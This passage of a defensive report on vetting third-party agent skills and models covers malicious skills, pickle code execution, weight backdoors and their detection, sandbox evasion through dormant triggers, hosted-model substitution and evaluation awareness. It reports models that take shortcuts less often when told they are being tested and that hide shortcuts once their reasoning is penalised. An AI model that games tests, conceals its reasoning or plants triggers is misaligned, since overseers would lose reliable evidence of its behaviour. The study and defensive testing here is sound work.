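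Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, got very different figures for Cisco's scanner on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. Without a language model, it caught 73 of the malicious skills but flagged 33 of the harmless ones. They counted any single alert as a verdict of "malicious", which probably explains part of the difference. Adding a small language model reduced the catches to 68 and raised the false alarms to 40. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which pools 9,740 skills from 13 public sources, found the same trade-off across tools. Detectors trained on examples kept their catch rate but flagged unfamiliar harmless skills, while ready-made scanners avoided false alarms but missed far more malicious skills.

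Even a fairly good scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. In a hypothetical marketplace of 10,000 skills, 50 are malicious. The marketplace's scanner catches 80% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 15% of the rest.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | 50 | 9,950 | 0.5% |
| Flagged | 40 | about 1,492 | about 2.6% |
| Passed | 10 | about 8,458 | about 0.12% |

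A flagged skill is five times as likely to be malicious as an average one, yet more than 97% of flagged skills are harmless. Liu and colleagues' reviewers took 15 to 30 minutes per skill. At that rate, reviewing the flagged skills to find the 40 malicious ones would take roughly 380 to 770 hours. The marketplace's operators will be tempted to make the scanner flag fewer skills or to approve flagged skills without proper review.

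Now suppose that malicious authors run the scanner themselves before uploading and get 90% of their skills past it. The passed group then contains 45 malicious skills, or 0.53%, slightly more than the original 0.5%. The share is higher because the scanner now flags harmless skills more often (15%) than malicious ones (10%), which also means that a flag is no longer a reason for suspicion.

The invoice company has an easier job than the marketplace because it has only one skill to check, with a forty-line script. An engineer can read the script in half an hour and compare each network call with the publisher's list. The publisher can revise a script until it passes a public scanner, but cannot test it against that engineer first. If the engineer cannot follow a script this short, that is reason enough to reject the skill, whether or not it proves to be malicious.

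### Model files that can run code

The first risk with a model comes from the file itself. Many publishers store weights in pickle, a general format for saving Python objects. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) explains that a pickle file is a small program whose instructions the loading software carries out to rebuild the saved object. Those instructions can call other functions on the machine, so opening a malicious file can be enough to run an attacker's code before the model produces any output.

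Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed as an alternative, holds only the numbers and a description of their layout. The security company Trail of Bits audited it, and EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* announced the result. This kind of evidence is hard to game because the format cannot carry code, so a supplier could run code through it only by exploiting a bug in the loading software.

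Publishers have nevertheless been slow to abandon pickle. *PickleFuzzer* cites a finding that monthly downloads from repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. *PickleBall* (2025) notes that publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file beside it. The company should therefore check which file its software loads.

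Model repositories scan files for malicious code. Hugging Face runs a malware scanner on every file at each change, and its *Pickle Scanning* page describes a list, shown on the site, of the outside functions that each pickle file imports. The site also displays results from other companies' scanners. *DITTO* (2026) found valid scan results for 8,859 pickle files in popular, recently created repositories. Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The "caution" label is hard to avoid because model files can contain code for legitimate reasons. However, a buyer who sees it on about a third of pickle files will soon learn to ignore it.

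A scanner's reliability depends heavily on how it treats unknown functions. A blocklist flags functions known to be dangerous and passes everything else. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* reports that the security firm ReversingLabs found two malicious models that a blocklist scan on Hugging Face had missed. The tool in Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) instead uses an allowlist, which accepts only functions known to be safe. An allowlist will reject some harmless files that use unusual functions, but a supplier cannot pass it just by using an unlisted function.

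### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

A model file that is safe to load can still contain a backdoor, which changes the model's behavior only when a particular trigger appears in its input. The invoice model might copy account numbers correctly for years, then pay a stranger whenever an invoice contains a certain phrase. Reading any single weight would not reveal the trigger.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that under certain conditions nobody can find such a backdoor in practice. They consider classifiers that answer +1 or −1, such as a bank's model for approving loans. An honest training procedure produces a classifier h. A dishonest one produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key, with which the attacker can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ that gets the opposite answer:

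h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test passes h and h̃ at almost exactly the same rate. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then almost exactly 1 for any test a buyer could feasibly run.

The theorem comes in two versions with different assumptions:

- *The tester can only query the model.* An attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist. No efficient tester can find even one input on which the original and the backdoored model differ.
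- *The tester also has the weights and the training data.* The proof covers two simple kinds of model: classifiers trained on random Fourier features, which are randomly chosen wave functions of the input, and networks with a single hidden layer of random units. The attacker uses the agreed training data and changes only the random numbers used in training. The result assumes that certain mathematical problems, on lattices for the first kind and on finding hidden structure in random data for the second, are too hard to solve efficiently.

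Neither result applies to an open-weight large language model from a stranger, because the signature version does not cover testers who can read the weights, and the stronger version does not cover large language models. Goldwasser and colleagues still conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party has to assume the risk of a backdoor.

By contrast, Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on attackers. Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor only through training labels that mark some inputs as triggers. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise them too. A trigger rule that is too hard to learn could not have entered the model this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters,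 no backdoor both worked for the attacker and defeated the defender.

This proof reassures a buyer less than it seems to, because the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and a company that merely suspects a backdoor has none. The proof also doesn't cover a publisher who tampers with the randomness of training or edits the weights directly, and Kaneko notes that the known cryptographic backdoors use these methods. It applies best when an outsider has slipped bad data into an honest publisher's training set.

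Detection of ordinary backdoors has improved in practice. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built by Microsoft researchers, that exploits models' tendency to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. It prompts the model to leak such text, then looks for the unusual patterns that triggers cause in the model's outputs and internal attention. Because the scanner has to run the model, it is only partly static analysis. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. On those counts, a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 8 in favour of the model being clean. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

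The method depends on the trigger appearing in the leaked text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that premise on a model whose trigger was writing that showed an obsessive interest in a fictional series, rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 samples of the model's text was related to the trigger, and that sample would not have activated it.

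*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a method that reads a model's weights without running the model. It ranks every token, or word fragment, in the model's vocabulary. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, it ranked part of the trigger phrase first. Both models tested were small, one of them with 360 million parameters. In eight models trained to resist the method, the trigger no longer came first in the overall ranking, although it still came first at some individual place in the weights. A defender who knew where to look could have found it, but a buyer would not know that in advance.

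The company could run such a scan on the invoice model and reject the model if the scan found a trigger. A clean result would make a crude backdoor less likely, but it would be weak evidence against a backdoor from a publisher who had trained the model to evade the scanner. To limit the damage a hidden trigger could do, the company can have the payment tool check each account number against the company's vendor register and refuse any that doesn't match. A backdoored model might still misread an amount, but it could not send money to an account outside the register.

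## Running the component in a sandbox

A file scan can find code in the invoice skill that can send data out, but it often cannot show whether that code will run. A sandbox is an isolated environment where a tester runs a component and records what it does. Running a skill also tests its written instructions, because an agent has to read and act on them.

### The procedure, applied to the invoice skill

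The company starts with a disposable virtual machine that holds no real data or passwords. The company copies the skill folder onto it and checks that the hash matches the one on file. The claim assumes ordinary network access, so the machine needs a connection that behaves like a normal one. The company can still record outgoing traffic and answer it from a fake server.

The company then plants decoys: fake access keys, a fake password for the accounting software, and 40 invented invoices with account numbers that appear nowhere else. A skill has no legitimate reason to send these to an unknown recipient. If the company uses new decoys for each run, it can trace a leak to the run that caused it.

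An agent with the same model and standing instructions as the company's agent enters the invoices as it would in normal use. Running the script alone would miss any sentence in the instructions that tells the agent to copy each invoice elsewhere. The invoices should include poor scans, foreign currencies, credit notes and missing totals, because the script may handle each differently.

While the component runs, monitoring software outside the agent's control logs every file opened or changed, every program started and every network connection. The agent's own summary can't replace this log, because a skill can contain instructions to leave things out.

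The last step is to compare the log with the written claim. In *SkillSentry*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) run the same task from the same starting state with and without the skill, and discard any effect that appears both times. Without this control, false alarms on harmless skills rose from about 3% to 10%. One tested skill was advertised as providing a read-only dashboard but came with a setup script that made a shared log folder writable by every user of the machine. The change appeared only when the skill was present, so the log contradicted the claim.

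For the invoice skill, the company might read its log like this:

| What the log shows | What it means for the claim |
|---|---|
| The script opens the invoice and writes a file of totals | This is the skill's job, so the claim stands |
| A decoy account number goes to an outside address | The claim is false |
| The script reads an invoice, then sends encrypted data to an outside address | The claim is probably false, and the publisher's list of addresses may be too |
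| The script reads the decoy access keys but sends nothing | The claim stands, but the skill has no need for the keys, which is reason enough to reject it |
| The agent never runs the script, or the run times out | The run is no evidence either way |

It is tempting to count the last case as a pass. Li and colleagues' system reports such a test as "unresolved".

The log can also show harm that the claim does not cover. If the skill replaces a vendor's account number with another, no data leaves the machine and the claim remains true. The company knows the correct account number on every invented invoice, so it should also check the payments the agent entered against those numbers.

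The same procedure works for a local MCP server if the tester can get it running. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) reports completing shallow runs for only 35 of 100 MCP repositories. The start-up's hosted server can't run in the company's sandbox. The company could open two trial accounts and try to read one account's ledger from the other, but it would see only the server's answers.

### What running skills has found

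In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) screened 98,380 skills from two public registries, using pattern rules and a language model to pick out 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate three to five times in a container, a lightweight kind of sandbox, with different inputs, fake access keys and a 60-second time limit. 762 candidates did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented address. Two researchers reviewed those and confirmed 157 as malicious, including an email skill that told the agent to copy every message to an outsider and not to mention it.

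That left 4,130 candidates unconfirmed, but not necessarily safe. The researchers read a random 413 of them and judged that 93.2% contained dormant triggers, meaning harmful behaviour that starts only under a condition the runs had not met. Another 1.9% were attacks spread over several sessions, and 4.9% were legitimate security tools. If all the dormant skills were malicious, the runs caught only about 4% of the malicious skills among the candidates.

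That figure is probably too pessimistic. The reviewers judged these skills without seeing them do harm, and the paper calls them "potential threats". It also reports that most of the 605 unconfirmed skills that behaved suspiciously were benign tools. These benign tools alone would make up more than 7% of the unconfirmed group, which is hard to reconcile with the 4.9% in the sample. The 157 are a minimum count, and the study can't establish what share of malicious skills a sandbox catches.

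*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process. The team used static analysis to narrow 66,157 ClawHub skills to 2,473 candidates, then ran every candidate in a sandbox. They confirmed 627 (25%) as malicious, compared with under 4% in the earlier study. The difference may be due more to how each team chose its candidates than to the sandboxes, because Zhao and colleagues used the sandbox runs only to support a manual review. Two publishers accounted for 88% of the confirmed skills.

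In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) built an automatic auditor that follows sensitive data through a run. When the agent or a script opens a protected file, such as one containing access keys, the sandbox supplies a marker in place of the secret. It then tracks the data from file to program to network, even if a program encrypts them. The auditor raises an alarm if marked data go to an address not on an approved list, or if the skill writes outside its permitted folders.

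The auditor detected 97% of 150 benchmark attacks, averaged over their original and disguised forms, with false alarms on 2% of harmless skills. A pass therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 29. Static scanners' detection rates fell by more than half when the team disguised the skills, while the auditor's stayed between 95% and 98%. Without the data tracking, the auditor still caught 96% of the attacks, but false alarms rose to 16% because many harmless skills also open sensitive files or use the network.

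The auditor detected 87% of the 622 real-world malicious skills it was tested on. *MalSkillBench* has 703 such skills from registries, but the team left out 81 because it could not reproduce their harm in a single Linux sandbox. A buyer's sandbox would presumably have trouble with those too, and counting them as misses would lower the detection rate to about 77%.

Most of the misses occurred because the agent read the malicious instruction and did not follow it. That is good news for a buyer who uses the same agent, but a different model might follow it. The company should therefore test the skill with the model it will use, and test again if it changes models. Other skills did nothing because they needed a live server or an account that the sandbox lacked, and a few ran past the 15-minute limit.

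Truong-Le and colleagues measured how much a sandbox adds to other evidence. An agent ran each skill once, for up to 300 seconds, with instructions to skip dangerous actions and record what it skipped. A group of language models then judged the skill from its files, the static findings, the sandbox record, or all three. The last column is calculated from the counts.

| Evidence the models received | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Harmless skills flagged, of 60 | Ratio of a pass |
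|---|---|---|---|
| Skill files only | 54 | 21 | 2.0 |
| Files and static findings | 28 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Files and sandbox record | 63 | 5 | 4.3 |
| Files, static findings and sandbox record | 68 | 5 | 6.1 |

The sandbox record made the largest difference. Static findings led the models to label too few skills malicious when there was no sandbox record, but helped them catch five more when there was one.

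However, the test skills probably make the sandbox look more effective than it is. Half of the malicious skills in the study's collection came from *MalSkillBench*, where every generated skill had already done harm in a sandbox. Ji and colleagues likewise kept only those real-world skills whose harm a sandbox could reproduce. Both selections tend to remove the skills that a sandbox is most likely to miss. Truong-Le and colleagues also say they did not test skills designed to evade their system.

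### How much clean runs prove

If a skill misbehaves in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with n clean runs, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

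| Clean runs | Failure rate they rule out |
|---|---|
| 30 | above about 10% |
| 300 | above about 1% |
| 3,000 | above about 0.1% |

300 clean runs support the claim that the invoice skill leaks data in under 1% of runs. At 153 seconds each, the average time Ji and colleagues' auditor took per skill, they would take about 13 hours on one machine. But the bound applies only to runs like those in the test. Entering the same 40 invoices 300 times shows how much the agent's behaviour varies from run to run, but very little about how it would handle other invoices.

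The bound is useful for accidental faults, which appear at much the same rate in testing and in use. It gives far less protection against a fault that somebody has hidden on purpose. Suppose the script sends out bank details only when an invoice contains a certain reference number, and that one test invoice in a million would contain it. The chance of meeting the trigger in 3,000 runs is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.003

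or about 0.3%. A malicious skill of this kind passes 99.7% of the time, so even if every honest skill passes, the likelihood ratio of a pass is only about 1.003. The company would need about 3 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing the theft, which would take one machine more than 14 years.

The statement "under 0.1% of runs" would still be true of this skill, but it would no longer be reassuring, because the publisher chose the reference number and can send the company an invoice containing it. An event that almost never happens in testing can then happen in use whenever the publisher wants. If the trigger were a date, test runs before that date would never produce the event unless the tester moved the machine's clock forward.

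Some published skills contain triggers of this kind. Liu and colleagues describe a skill that downloaded a second program only if it had full administrator rights and was running outside working hours on a machine whose name suggested a production system. Two other skills waited for a codeword.

### Getting more of the behaviour to appear

The researchers propose several remedies for this problem. Liu and colleagues recommend monitoring for longer and under a wider range of conditions. Longer runs catch a script that waits ten minutes, but they don't help with one that waits for a codeword. Running out of time was a minor cause of the misses that Ji and colleagues analysed.

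A single run can also mislead, because an agent may follow an instruction on one attempt and ignore it on the next. Truong-Le and colleagues ran each skill once and say that their results don't show how stable the verdicts are. Ji and colleagues suggest repeating runs with differently worded requests. They also propose training a special agent to carry out every instruction in a skill, including those an ordinary agent would refuse. This would address their largest cause of misses, but the result wouldn't show whether the buyer's own agent would have obeyed.

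A more realistic sandbox helps when a skill checks for certain conditions before it acts. Liu and colleagues warn that a skill may recognise a container from its files or timing. Ji and colleagues recommend varied environments and simulated outside services. A buyer has an advantage over a marketplace because it can copy its own folder names, software and working hours, which are the conditions that matter for its decision.

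Adding variety at random is still inefficient. Li and colleagues found that runs without guidance from the skill's files caught only 8% of malicious skills on one benchmark and 4% on another. These percentages are rough, because each probably comes from about 25 malicious skills. The full system caught 96% and 95%. It looks in the files for behaviour that seems to go beyond the skill's stated task, then creates the conditions that would trigger it. If a script checks for a particular file, for example, the system adds a decoy with that name. The method took about two minutes per skill on a sample of 200, while each scanner in the comparison took less than a minute. It depends on finding the condition in the files, so it can still miss one that is well hidden there.

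None of these remedies is a guarantee. Ji and colleagues compare the problem to the known impossibility of perfect malware detection and write that the goal is to reduce the risk. A sandbox report that finds no harmful behavior should therefore list the conditions the tester tried.

### What a cheating supplier has to do

A malicious skill only has to look harmless to pass a file scan, and it can then steal from every user from the first day. It passes a sandbox test only if it doesn't steal during the test, so the supplier has to make the theft depend on a condition that is false in the sandbox and true for enough victims to make the theft worthwhile. Narrowing the condition makes it less likely to come true during the test but spares most of the potential victims.

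The condition that triggers a harmful step may also reveal that the skill is malicious. A script that extracts totals from PDF files has little reason to check the machine's name or the time of day, so an engineer reading its forty lines would notice such a check, even if the harmful step that followed were hard to recognise.

A supplier can still evade a sandbox test by making the skill delay its harmful step or check for signs of a sandbox. Ji and colleagues point out that a skill's instructions can also get the agent to work out whether it is in a sandbox, or to stop before the harmful step, and that a model may recognise a test without any such prompting. If the skill has a legitimate reason to send data to the supplier's server, the log will show the transfer but not what the supplier does with the data. A sandbox test also does not prevent changes to the skill after approval.

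How easily a supplier can use these options depends partly on who runs the sandbox. As with scanners, a publisher can practise on a marketplace's sandbox by uploading one version after another. The publisher normally can't do this with the invoice company's private sandbox, which has its own invented vendors and working hours.

The company's best plan is to combine the two kinds of examination. The engineer lists every condition in the script and the instructions, including dates, file names, amounts and replies from outside servers. The testers then run the skill with each condition true and with it false, and add a few hundred ordinary runs to look for accidental faults. If the testers can't create one of the conditions, such as a reply from a server that only the publisher controls, the result for that part of the skill is unresolved. The claim is that the skill sends no invoice data out,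 so the company could ask the publisher to remove the connection, or block it whenever the skill is in regular use.

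## Testing a third-party model's behaviour

An engineer can read the invoice skill's forty-line script to find conditions worth testing, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. The company therefore has to give the model many invoices containing hidden text and count the wrong payments. It claims that the hidden text misleads the model in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such invoices.

### A test of the invoice model, step by step

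The company starts by specifying what it will test. The claim already identifies the weights, the standing instructions and the connected tool, so the company adds the software that runs the model and the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. A product name alone is too vague. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model sold under two names with different safeguards, plus an optional fast mode.

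Next, the company writes its own tests from past invoices and keeps them private. It replaces the bank details with invented ones and adds hidden instructions of, say, 25 kinds, such as white text or a false note from the finance director. It also runs each invoice without the hidden text. If the model enters a wrong account only when the hidden text is present, it probably followed the text. If it enters a wrong account with and without the hidden text, it probably misread the invoice. The company counts unprocessed invoices separately, because a model that refuses every invoice never enters a wrong account.

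By the 3/n rule, 3,000 invoices without a wrong payment would rule out an error rate above about 1 in 1,000. But even a good model may make a mistake in a test that long, so the company might prefer a larger test that allows one or two.

| Invoices tested | Wrong payments allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 74% | 5% |
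| 4,750 | 1 | 92% | 5% |
| 6,300 | 2 | 97% | 5% |

The company has to choose a row before it starts. If it plans for 3,000 invoices but extends the test to 4,750 whenever it sees one wrong payment, a model with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 will pass nearly 8% of the time.

Invoices that resemble one another provide less evidence than their number suggests. A common approximation for the number of independent tests they are worth is

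n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of invoices, m is the number that share each layout, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly results for the same layout agree. If the company builds 4,750 invoices from 50 layouts, m is 95. With ρ at 0.1, the test is worth only about 457 independent invoices, and even a perfect result would rule out only rates above about 0.7%.

An average can also hide a weakness. Suppose 24 of the 25 kinds of hidden instruction never work and the last works 2.5% of the time. The average is 0.1%, but a stranger who discovers the one that works can put it in every invoice. The company should therefore report the worst kind as well as the average:

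> At the recorded settings, the model entered a wrong account for 1 of 4,750 invoices with hidden instructions (0.02%, upper 95% limit 0.1%). For the kind of instruction that caused the mistake, the result was 1 of 190 (0.5%, upper 95% limit 2.5%). Both limits assume the invoices are independent.

This would support the claim for the mixture of instructions in the test. But the claim assumes the attacker can write anything, so the company should run a few thousand more invoices with the kind of instruction that worked.

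### Why a published score may not carry over

The publisher's table of results could save the company this work, but it might be misleading even if every number is correct.

A model may do well on a public test because it has seen the test before. Publishers train models on text from the web, which includes many public tests, often with their answers. A model trained on a public set of hidden instructions may have learned to ignore those instructions without learning to ignore new ones. This can happen without any intent to cheat. To check, the company can reword a sample of the test and compare the model's scores on the two versions. A much lower score on the reworded version suggests that the model has seen the original, although the new wording might be harder. Running both versions on a model released before the test was public can help to separate these explanations, because that model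 should score about the same on both unless the new wording is harder.

Selective reporting is harder to detect from outside. The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026) examined Google's launch claims for its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google's comparison table had 19 rows. Argon led in 13, tied in one and trailed in five, so Google did not hide its losses there. But the only headline claim with an outside check was Argon's lead on the Vals Index, where it was only 1.9 points ahead of a model that Google had left off its chart. The Stochastic Parrot is a machine-run site, so its audit should be checked before anyone relies on it. A buyer can ask a model's publisher for a list of every safety test it ran on the released version, including those it did not report.

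The model that answers the buyer's requests may also differ from the one in the table, and suppliers sometimes disclose this. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that safeguards would send some Fable 5 queries to Claude Opus 4.8, in under 5% of sessions on average. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how this caused problems for independent evaluators. In Anthropic's coding tool, a log recorded the switch but the answer did not mention it. Through the programming interface, the same safeguard produced a refusal, and evaluators could either score it as a failure or send the query to Opus 4.8. Some evaluators therefore tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others measured the service as customers received it. These approaches can produce different scores for the same product name.

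### Detecting a substituted model

If the invoice company runs the weights on its own machines, the hash shows which model it has. If it rents the model from a host, it receives only text, and the host could cut costs by sending some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a statistical test for this substitution. The auditor needs the advertised model's weights to calculate how likely that model was to produce each answer.

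For each token in an answer, the auditor's copy gives a probability. The token's surprisal, s, is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a token with a 50% chance has a surprisal of about 0.7 and one with a 1% chance about 4.6. The copy also gives the average surprisal to expect at that point, H, and its variance, σ². The score for the whole answer is

z = Σ(s − H) ÷ √(Σσ²)

A score near 0 is typical of the advertised model, while a score above 3 is rare.

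Honest hosts make this harder because they choose different temperatures, discourage repeated words or add their own standing instructions, usually without documenting it. These choices tend to shift all the answers together, whereas a substitute model adds individual answers that look odd. The test therefore finds the temperature at which the batch's scores sum closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. To learn how high that count can go with an honest host, the auditor generates answers locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, and raises an alarm only if the host's count is higher.

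The researchers ran the test on 26 services that appeared to be honest, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each. They then simulated dishonest hosts by mixing in real answers from other models. With 200 requests and a substitute answering 10% of them, the test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The table gives some of the results.

| Advertised model | Substitute and type of answer | Caught with 200 requests | Caught with 400 requests |
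|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Smaller relative, short answers | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Another company's model, longer answers | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release from an outside host, longer answers | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release from an outside host, short answers | 33% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release from its developer, longer answers | 0% | 0% |

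A pass is therefore good evidence against some substitutes and no evidence against others. When the test detects 69% of substitutions and raises almost no false alarms, a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 3.2. In the last row the ratio is 1, and the test still caught only 7% of cases when the previous release answered a quarter of the 200 requests. The company should find out which substitutes a test can catch before relying on a pass.

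The comparison also included an earlier method from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). When the researchers set it to tolerate the same honest variation, it caught none of the main 10% substitutions on short answers. The 2025 paper's advice to make audit requests look like ordinary traffic still applies, because a host that recognises an audit can treat it differently. The newer test costs under $0.16 in fees for 200 requests, so the company could afford to repeat it weekly.

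### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Even the right model may behave differently in a test than in use. Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026), in *Evasive Intelligence*, compare the problem to the sandbox evasion that malware analysts have dealt with for decades. They argue that a model receives the test setup as part of its input, so the setup can change what the model does. Training can produce this effect even if nobody intended it. The paper does not claim that AI agents are malware or have stable goals.

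Models are fairly good at recognising tests when someone asks them to. In *EvalDetectBench*, a study by LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. They asked each model up to five questions about whether a transcript came from a test. They then measured the chance that a model would give a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with the four open models between 0.78 and 0.81. Within each family of closed models, the newest did best. The study did not examine whether models think about tests unprompted or act differently when they do.

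Anthropic has tried to measure test awareness by looking inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum essay by cheema (2026), discusses the results in the November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the evidence of test awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

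*Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a figure of about 29% for transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test. The figure therefore does not belong in the same series.

The essay criticises the November card for giving little or no estimate of how test awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The direction matters because a model might behave better when it infers that it is being watched, or worse when it infers that its actions have no real consequences.

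*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, which reports a small experiment by another forum writer, peralice (2026), suggests that the effect can be large. On a task that tempted the model to cheat by taking a shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The work took a couple of days, the comparison used one task, and the author calls the findings very tentative.

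Other evidence points to smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% between conditions they could take to be observed and unobserved. It also cites a finding that models' stated awareness of a test has little effect on what they do. The size of the effect probably varies a lot between models, so a buyer can't assume it is negligible. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

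The invoice company's test could miss even a modest weakness. Suppose the model obeys hidden instructions in 0.5% of ordinary invoices, five times the permitted rate, but recognises 95% of the test invoices as tests and never obeys those. Its rate in the test is then 0.025%, and it has a 47% chance of getting through 3,000 invoices without a wrong payment. If it recognised none of them, that chance would be less than one in a million. A larger test would give a more precise estimate of the 0.025% rate, but not of the 0.5% rate on ordinary invoices.

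### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The company could read it for signs that the model noticed a hidden instruction or suspected a test, but how much the reasoning reveals depends on how the publisher trained the model.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

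*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's safety report which shows that the 61% is a fall in how often the model's reasoning used words related to cheating. Over the same period, features of its solutions that are associated with cheating became 26% more common, so the model seemed to take more shortcuts while talking about them less. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, such talk stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall. The experiment was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

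The change can be expressed as a likelihood ratio, assuming the model never mentions a shortcut it did not take. At the start of the run, reasoning that mentioned no shortcut was about 8.9 times as likely when the model had taken none as when it had taken one (1 ÷ 0.112). By the end, it was only about 2.7 times as likely (1 ÷ 0.364). At both points, reasoning that mentions a shortcut is strong evidence that the model took one, because a model is unlikely to invent one.

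Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The invoice company should ask the publisher whether any stage of training rewarded or penalised the reasoning, and give clean reasoning little weight if the publisher does not answer. Even a truthful answer may not be enough. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually able to control what it writes in its reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because the benchmark for this ability did not yet exist.

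Some models may also do part of their reasoning without writing it down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique for working outside the usual sequential reasoning. If so, its written reasoning would show less of how it reached an answer.

### Making tests harder to recognise

The simplest remedy is not to announce the test. Aonzo and colleagues recommend repeating tests at unpredictable times after deployment. They also recommend running the same task in several setups and reporting the worst result. These principles come from malware analysis, and the paper does not measure how well they work on AI models. The Fable 5.2 experiment provides some indirect support, since the model took shortcuts almost five times as often without the line about a benchmark.

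The company can put test invoices into the agent's ordinary queue if the clerk knows which payments to reject. Aonzo and colleagues call a similar arrangement a shadow execution. The agent uses realistic tools, but the tester blocks irreversible actions.

Data from real use should also make a test more convincing. OpenAI researchers proposed in 2025 that testers take a real conversation, remove the last answer and have the new model write a replacement. Li and colleagues found that this leaves traces of the original model. That model's identity explained 8.4% to 11.3% of the variation in how test-like the transcripts seemed, and replacing as many as the last nine messages did not steadily reduce that share. These traces are a problem for measuring test recognition, but they do not show that models recognise such tests. The invoice company can avoid the problem by starting from its vendors'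 own invoices, which leaves only the hidden text and the changed bank details as possible clues.

Access to the model's internals has the best experimental support. Li and colleagues describe earlier studies in which simple classifiers detected test awareness in the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. When researchers in other studies strengthened or suppressed the internal patterns linked to awareness, the models' safety-related behaviour changed. A tester can therefore estimate how a model would behave if it did not think it was in a test. But this method can also miss test awareness. Anthropic has full access to its own models, and the limitations section of its *Risk Report* (2026) still includes the possibility that test awareness is more common than the company believes.

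Outsiders usually can't examine a closed model this way, but the invoice model's weights are public. The company could hire a laboratory to suppress the model's test awareness and rerun a few thousand of the invoices. If wrong payments become more common, the company should check on invoices without hidden text whether the intervention made the model worse at reading them. If it didn't, the company should judge the claim by the higher rate.

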